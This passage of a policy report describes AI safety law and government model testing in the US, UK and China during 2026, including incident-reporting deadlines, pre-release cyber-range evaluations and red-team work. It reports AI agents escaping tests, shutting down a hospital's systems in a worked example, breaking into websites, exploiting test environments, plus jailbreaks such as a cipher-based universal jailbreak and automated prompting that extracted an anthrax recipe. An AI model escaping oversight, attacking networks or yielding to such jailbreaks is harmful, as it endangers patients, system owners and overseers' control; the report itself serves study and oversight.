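Suppose a developer finds at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has escaped a test and shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital says a patient was injured as a result. On Friday 5 March, engineers confirm from their logs that the agent caused the shutdown.

If patients are still in danger on Monday, either state's law gives the developer until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to warn a suitable authority.

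In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred, or earlier, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Monday's facts are probably enough for that belief, so the report is due at DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, a day before the engineers finish. The developer can correct the report later.

California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. If the company discovered it on Monday, 1 March, it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. The company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the cause, which would move the deadline to 20 March. New York's wording makes it much harder to justify waiting until the company is certain.

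If the agent had stolen the hospital's files and nobody had been hurt, the developer would probably not have had to report the theft to California under the interpretation the state adopted after the Hugging Face attack. New York's definition has the same wording, so its shorter deadline would make no difference unless DIGIT wrote a rule to cover such cases.

### The federal challenge

President Trump wants a single, light national standard for AI. An executive order he signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that standard, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The Justice Department set up a task force to bring the lawsuits. Under the order, states that do not comply also risk losing broadband funding that Congress has approved, GovTech reported.

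An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, requires a statute or a regulation authorized by one. Without either, the federal government has to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution. It could argue that SB 53 burdens trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the pork sold there came from other states. It could also argue that forcing a company to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. xAI made a similar argument in December 2025, when it sued over a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data.

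The order has not stopped any of the three frontier laws. California is applying SB 53, and New York has opened its registration portal.

Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. That would leave states free to set stricter rules, whereas the administration wants something closer to a limit on what they can require.

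### One national rule, or states first

Frontier models are used across the country, and an incident rarely stays inside one state. Supporters of a single federal rule argue that separate state deadlines and forms take engineers away from handling the emergency, and that federal agencies have classified intelligence and technical staff that a state disaster office lacks. If 50 states wrote different safety tests, a developer might have to meet the strictest one everywhere.

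The three frontier laws cover the same few companies, use the same thresholds and require largely the same documents, so they do not yet look much like that patchwork. According to Mondaq, OpenAI designed a single governance framework to fit all three. California and New York have also planned for a federal system by letting their offices accept incident reports made under federal rules at least as strict as their own. The argument about expertise is stronger, because a state office can receive a report on a model that finds software vulnerabilities but will usually need federal help to judge how dangerous the model is.

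Supporters of state action say that waiting for Congress has meant having no binding duties. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar laws but had been unwilling to. Newsom also wants national rules. In the meantime, Congress could learn from the states whether short deadlines produce useful reports and whether audits find real problems.

A federal statute with equivalent duties would be better than three state laws, provided it also funded enforcement staff. If Congress overrode the state laws before enacting those duties, American developers would no longer have to report incidents under any law written for frontier models.

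### What the November elections changed

The elections left the three laws in place and made other states more likely to pass similar ones. Democrats flipped six governorships, which gave them 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress.

On 18 November, California Governor Newsom's administration recommended new safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and powers to act in emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Term limits kept Newsom from running again, so the legislature and the new governor who takes office in January will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

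Legal 500 reports that thirteen new state attorneys general take office in January. Democrats won the post from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. None of those five states has a law like SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but their attorneys general can use ordinary consumer-protection law. A few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that broke into other companies' websites. States could bring such a suit over an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover.

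## The US bodies that test models before release

The federal government tests models through CAISSI, in the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), with help from the Energy Department's laboratories. None of these federal bodies can order a developer to hand over a model. California, New York and Illinois rely on developers to assess their own models.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

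The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute, following a 2023 executive order on AI, and placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST writes technical guidance for industry but does not regulate it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre took its present name in autumn 2026, when federal offices were replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

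The 2025 change gave the centre a more competitive and commercial purpose. It still tests American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also compares them with foreign rivals and looks for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) in models from adversary countries. According to NIST, the centre also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That task can conflict with testing, since a finding that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign regulator who wants to restrict it.

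CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. The agreements cover tests before and after release, along with related research. When those three joined, the Commerce Department said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

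The centre does this on $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because the centre is also spending half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The UK AI Security Institute has several times as much as either figure.

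The office is too small to employ enough specialists in virology, nuclear physics and hacking, so it relies on those at other agencies. In November 2024 it launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members included the NSA, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. Members design tests together, assess national security risks and try to make models misbehave. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

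### What the centre's tests measure

CAISI's reports on Chinese models give outsiders the best view of its methods. The 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, judged that the model, released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model then available. GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. By this measure, Z.ai was about six months behind the American developers overall and about four months behind in cyber ability.

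The centre compares models on a common scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91% of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 53% of the time.

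The centre also tested GLM-5.2 against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. NIST (2026) reported that the model seemed potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. But people who run their own copy of an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with it.

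On 24 November, CAISSI asked for public comment on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift usually means how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Suppose 80 volunteers try to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, 40 of them with a model and 40 with only a search engine. Twelve of those with the model succeed, compared with six of those without it:

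uplift = 12/40 − 6/40 = 30% − 15% = 15 percentage points

With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the model may not have helped at all. A larger trial would show whether it helped but take longer, and a developer about to release a model may not want to wait.

### How section 3 of the June order works

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for testing models before release, this time led by security agencies. The order gave officials 60 days to set it up. A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

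1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA maintain a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as covered. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.
2. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building is above the threshold. The NSA Director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA.
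3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The two sides need terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the risk of a leak by insiders.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers get a similar model.
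5. The developer decides when to release the model to everyone else.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, although many press accounts describe them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, the government's access could start on 30 January. If the government kept its access until a public release on 1 April, it would have had the model for 61 days.

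The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft had a 90-day period, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in Rosen and O'Brien's collection *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies give them.

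Bearman also criticises the benchmark's focus on cyber capabilities, which would leave out a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to design a pathogen. His colleague Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to include models that companies keep for their own use. The order lets developers ask about any model under development, but it ties the government's access to a planned release. Without one, there is no date from which to count back the 30 days.

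The secret threshold is also harder to plan around than the computing thresholds in EU and California law. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know whether its model is covered until the NSA tells it. Companies had no chance to comment publicly on the criteria.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework for this process had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that AI companies including those three had still not seen the details before a briefing the next day. Both reports could be right if officials showed the companies a draft but not the final version.

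*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies as attending the briefing. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that only participating companies would get the details. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News looked into it on 10 September, and the White House does not seem to have released it since.

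Keeping a benchmark secret is easier to justify than keeping a framework secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published questions. Publishing the framework's rules on who sees a model, for how long and what happens to the results would give a hacker little help. Without those rules, companies that were not briefed cannot tell what they would be agreeing to, and allied governments do not know whether they can qualify as trusted partners.

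OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". This is the clearest public example of a company using the framework. Forlini reported that, before the framework was ready, the government had worked closely with OpenAI on GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names six companies taking part: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. This list may be incomplete, because neither the companies nor the government has to say who took part or what the tests found.

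### What the NSA and the weapons laboratories add

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps defend the US government's most sensitive ones. Its staff therefore know what a skilled attacker can do without AI, which is the baseline for judging whether a new model makes attacks easier. They also have classified facilities. A realistic test might use a copy of a military network or an unpublished flaw in widely used software, and neither should be kept on a developer's ordinary servers.

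The agency's AI Security Center, set up in 2023 and now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, does part of this work. On 16 October it joined CAISSI and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies want developers to assume that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their test environments. The guidance recommends strict limits on what an agent can reach over the network and a quick way to shut it down. After the summer's break-ins, government testers need this advice as much as companies do.

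The Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, can answer questions that a private developer legally cannot. US law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret, even if a private citizen works it out independently. A company therefore cannot keep an accurate answer key for a test of bomb-making knowledge. If its model produced a correct design, its engineers might not recognise it, and a government scientist could not confirm it to anyone without a security clearance. To address this, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, to test its models and build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations.

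Energy Department laboratories also employ chemists and biologists, and some of the laboratories have full-scale equipment for studying attacks on power grids and other physical systems. Christopher Covino of IAPS says the laboratories have the expertise and test sites to lead trials of defensive AI for critical infrastructure. Section 3 of the June order does not name the Energy Department, although it allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". TRAINS gives the laboratories a clearer role in testing, but CAISI, which chairs it, was in trouble for much of 2026.

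### CAISSI's difficult year

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. An official told reporters that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November the centre still had only an acting head, Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST.

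In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. Around the same time, the Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

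Then in June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. The concern was that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre still published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, the incident guidance in October and the draft on uplift in November, so the Associated Press went too far when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The pause seems to have affected reports on American models most, and those are the reports the American public has most reason to want.

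The Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect because it may leave no written record of who asked for what.

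The centre's technical staff remained well regarded through much of this. Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, was still its head of AI safety in July. Yet several employees have left, and the centre's technical skill did not give it influence over the biggest decision of the summer. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order, and Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities. According to Transformer, the tests had little effect on what happened next, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers and cabinet members.

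### A civilian tester or an intelligence agency

At the end of June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the civilian centre, CAISI, continue its work and publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In the *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argued that AI companies already trusted the centre's experts and that its public comparisons of Chinese and American models were useful to the country. Other researchers can also find mistakes in published methods, which they cannot do with a classified benchmark.

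Foreign developers may also find a civilian tester easier to accept. Ropes & Gray warns that giving an unreleased model to an American signals-intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in the developer's home country. The NSA also has a possible conflict of interest, because it uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets and a model that finds thousands of these flaws would be valuable to it. No public evidence shows that this has influenced a review, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had.

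Those who prefer the NSA can argue that a detailed public report on what a model can break into would help attackers, and that only a security agency can compare the model with the methods of foreign hackers. The NSA also has far more money and staff than CAISI. Brianna Rosen of IAPS welcomed the classified benchmarks and closer work with industry as steps towards a more systematic approach. A test is also of little use if the testers spend the 30 days waiting for clearances and secure computers.

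Civilian officials can hold clearances, though, and under TRAINS they already work with the NSA. Gizmodo reported that some administration officials thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The stronger objection to relying on CAISI is that the White House recently removed its director and paused its reports despite its civilian status, so putting it in charge would not by itself make testing independent.

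The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, wants the Pentagon to bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take more time and resources, which is a drawback when access lasts 30 days at most. The centres do depend on government contracts, however, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the Pentagon.

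It would be most sensible to divide the testing by expertise. The NSA would run the secret cyber tests, the Energy Department's laboratories would handle nuclear questions and some chemical and biological ones, and CAISI would coordinate the work and publish what it safely could. The government could do most of this through TRAINS without a new law. It would also need to protect the testers, for instance by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and letting the centre send its findings to Congress without White House approval. Those protections would last only if Congress made them law.

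### After a test finds a danger

If the NSA found on day 20 that a covered model could take control of a widely used hospital system, Section 3 would give the agency no power to delay the release. The developer could fix the model, limit access to it, or release it unchanged on day 31. CAISI's voluntary agreements give it no such power either. Transformer notes that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to follow the centre's advice.

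In practice, companies have good reasons to cooperate, since they want to avoid a disaster and outside testers sometimes find problems their own staff missed. The government also applies pressure outside the framework. In June, about two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Semafor called the new reviews "nominally voluntary".

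Taking part could also become an unofficial legal standard. Ropes & Gray notes that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to set the level of care expected of a whole industry. If a model later caused serious damage, the victims' lawyers would probably ask why its developer had skipped a test that its competitors accepted.

These pressures work best on large American companies that need government goodwill, export permissions or federal contracts. They have less effect on foreign developers, or on smaller ones that publish their weights and have no federal business to lose. They also depend on officials wanting to act. If the White House is more worried about slowing the industry than about a test result, the developer is guided only by its own judgement and any promises it made under the framework. Bearman wanted the framework to set out how companies must respond to findings before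 releasing a model more widely, but the public cannot check whether the final text does so. Several members of Congress have drafted bills that would give CAISSI a statutory role, but none had become law as of early December.

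## The UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts abroad

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no more legal power over developers than the US Commerce Department's testing centre, but it has more money and a better record of getting its findings noticed. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found but none from the American centre.

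### A research institute inside a ministry

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023, at first as a taskforce under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who still chairs it. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Its brief then ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute kept most of its work on extreme risks, and still studies whether models can evade control, copy themselves or do AI research on their own.

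UK AISI is a directorate of DSIT, the science and technology ministry. AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts its government backing at £360 million, which presumably covers several years. Transformer reported that AISI's funding was almost six times the American centre's.

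Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now direct the AI Security Institute. Their predecessor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She became the institute's vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

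These connections bring the institute attention that its legal status alone would not. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He drew on the institute's research, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to less than five months.

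Developers share models with the institute before release under voluntary agreements, so a company can choose which models to share, how early to share them, and how much technical access to give.

### Two simulated break-ins

The institute's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version finished it in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

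With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. Better evidence of progress comes from Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the later version of Mythos Preview solved and the first version did not. The Last Ones was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

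The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate Windows account systems for office staff, network management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software monitors the machines. The designers had planted a route in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way to the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

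Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run that finished. The figures below come from the institute's reports, The Decoder, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
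| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | n/a |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours and $168 |

A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still have a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

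The institute acknowledged that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly. They therefore started further inside the network than the designers intended, though without login details. This makes the result better evidence of what a model can do after getting in than of whether it can get in. The range also had no human security team, and the institute had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

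### One evaluation from access to outcome

The Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the few evaluations that outsiders can follow most of the way through. OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of the model without the safeguards against cyberattacks that customers get. Testers want these safeguards off so they can measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. The institute ran the model on its own cyber range, disconnected from the internet.

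Burnham saw the findings before he spoke on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The public, including customers and network defenders, saw them the next day, about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on general sale.

OpenAI was free to delay the model, restrict it or change nothing. It told reporters that the released version had tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, and that anyone who wanted wider access had to pass extra security checks. OpenAI did not attribute these measures to the British test in its reported statement, and it had restricted the cyber abilities of earlier models too, so this case does not show that the institute got a safeguard changed.

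### What developers have changed

The evidence is better for the institute's other main kind of test, in which its red team leaves a model's safeguards on and tries to break them. In one session, four testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The Indian Express that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

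Anthropic and OpenAI have both described fixing weaknesses that government testers found. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American testers had found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The method disguised harmful requests with ciphers and similar tricks, and Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards as a result. OpenAI wrote in the same month that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes.

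These accounts are specific enough to show that the institute's findings changed products. But they come from the companies themselves and omit most of what an outsider would need to check a fix, such as the original attack and its success rate before and after. Some of these omissions are justified, because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. But UK AISI could publish the success rates without revealing the method.

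Safeguards across the industry seem to be getting harder to break, though the institute's testers still broke every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the institute's reports and how much from the companies' own work.

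### Partners in cyber defence and research

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks, brings the institute's results to people who can act on them. It helped review the design of Zero Energy. When the results came out, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

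Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also cited the institute's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and on that basis he expects anyone to be able to download a model with Astra's cyber skills during 2027. The American centre similarly estimated that GLM-5.2 trails the frontier by four months in cyber ability.

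The institute also funds research outside government with more than £15 million in grants. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 and offers grants of up to £1 million for work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Their support adds money and computing power, but it means the institute raises research funds from companies whose models it tests.

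### The US agreement and the international network

In April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would share research and test models together. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The memorandum gives the UK no right to any company's model, and it does not stop a US official from asking a company to hold one back.

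A broader network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes had already done.

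The network's joint tests have mostly examined testing methods. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same questions on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, several languages and the model's tendency to make things up. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or can carry out cyberattacks. The testers wanted to learn how much small differences in set-up change a score, because a British result is of little use to Japan if Japanese testers cannot reproduce it. The exercises used models that were already available, so they gave smaller members practice but no early warning about unreleased models.

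Countries also make separate deals. In May 2026, the UK and Australia signed one that covers sharing findings on frontier models and exchanging staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. UK AISI's most widely used export may be Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes use it, including the American one, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

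### China's counterpart

China was not a founding member of the network. Its nearest equivalent to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese researchers presented in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit. CnAISDA has little in common with UK AISI beyond its subject, although the Indian Express lists China among the countries that have formed institutes like Britain's.

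CnAISDA's Chinese name describes it as a "research network", which is more accurate than its English name. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. It is not a government department and has no regulatory powers. Some of its members evaluate models and publish the results, but CnAISDA does not run a national programme to test models before release. The official check on public chatbots remains the CAC's filing procedure, which mostly tests content.

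CnAISDA's main work is international. Chinese experts needed a counterpart to the foreign institutes, and CnAISDA's leading figures, such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, are well known at international meetings. They speak for a part of China's research community that has official approval, but they cannot make commitments for Chinese developers or for the Chinese government, which negotiates through the foreign ministry. A British scientist who found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model could probably reach the right engineers through CnAISDA, but would have no assurance that anyone would order a fix.

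### When Washington asked for a delay

Britain has no developer comparable to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose strongest models come from the United States, so UK AISI depends on American companies for access to such models. By September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

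Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is publicly known to have missed. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

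On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access and was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that figure is the gap between two press reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter.

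When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was right to be cautious, because the British government regained its access through personal diplomacy, and a new president, a trade dispute or another alarming model could end it again.

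Companies can also withdraw their cooperation without any pressure from Washington, which could make the institute reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them. Its cyber reports show little sign of this, and OpenAI kept cooperating after the institute published its results on GPT-6 Astra. But a report that a model is very good at hacking may do a developer less commercial harm than a report that its safeguards are poor, and the public does not always learn whose safeguards failed. The New York Times, for example, agreed not to name the chatbot that gave out the anthrax recipe.

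### Whether a law would do better

Defenders of the British approach point out that UK AISI has gained access through skill and trust that others have not gained through legal powers. It was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. The EU has a far stronger law but had to wait months to test Mythos. Companies have reason to cooperate with the institute because its red team finds flaws that they would rather fix before criminals discover them. A developer that hands over a model only to avoid a court fine has little reason to supply more than the minimum.

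The comparison with the EU is not quite fair, because the AI Office's enforcement powers began only in August, four months after that first British test. Legal powers and voluntary access also solve different problems. A law would help most when a developer refuses to cooperate or sends its model too late for useful tests. The EU's experience with Mythos suggests that a law would help much less against an American export order.

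Britain would probably do best to keep the voluntary agreements and add a modest legal power to use when a company selling in the UK refuses a reasonable request. Parliament has not created one, and ministers may fear that even a modest power would damage the relationships on which access now depends.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access in any case. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted evaluators, set testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. The institute could do most of this even after another American refusal to grant access. But the work would take scarce technical staff away from testing, and Burnham and the NCSC take the institute's advice seriously largely because those staff have examined the newest models themselves.

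## The bodies that control chip and model exports

The US Commerce Department issued the export order that delayed Europe's tests of Mythos. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more often controls exports of hardware, which is much easier to stop at a border than software.

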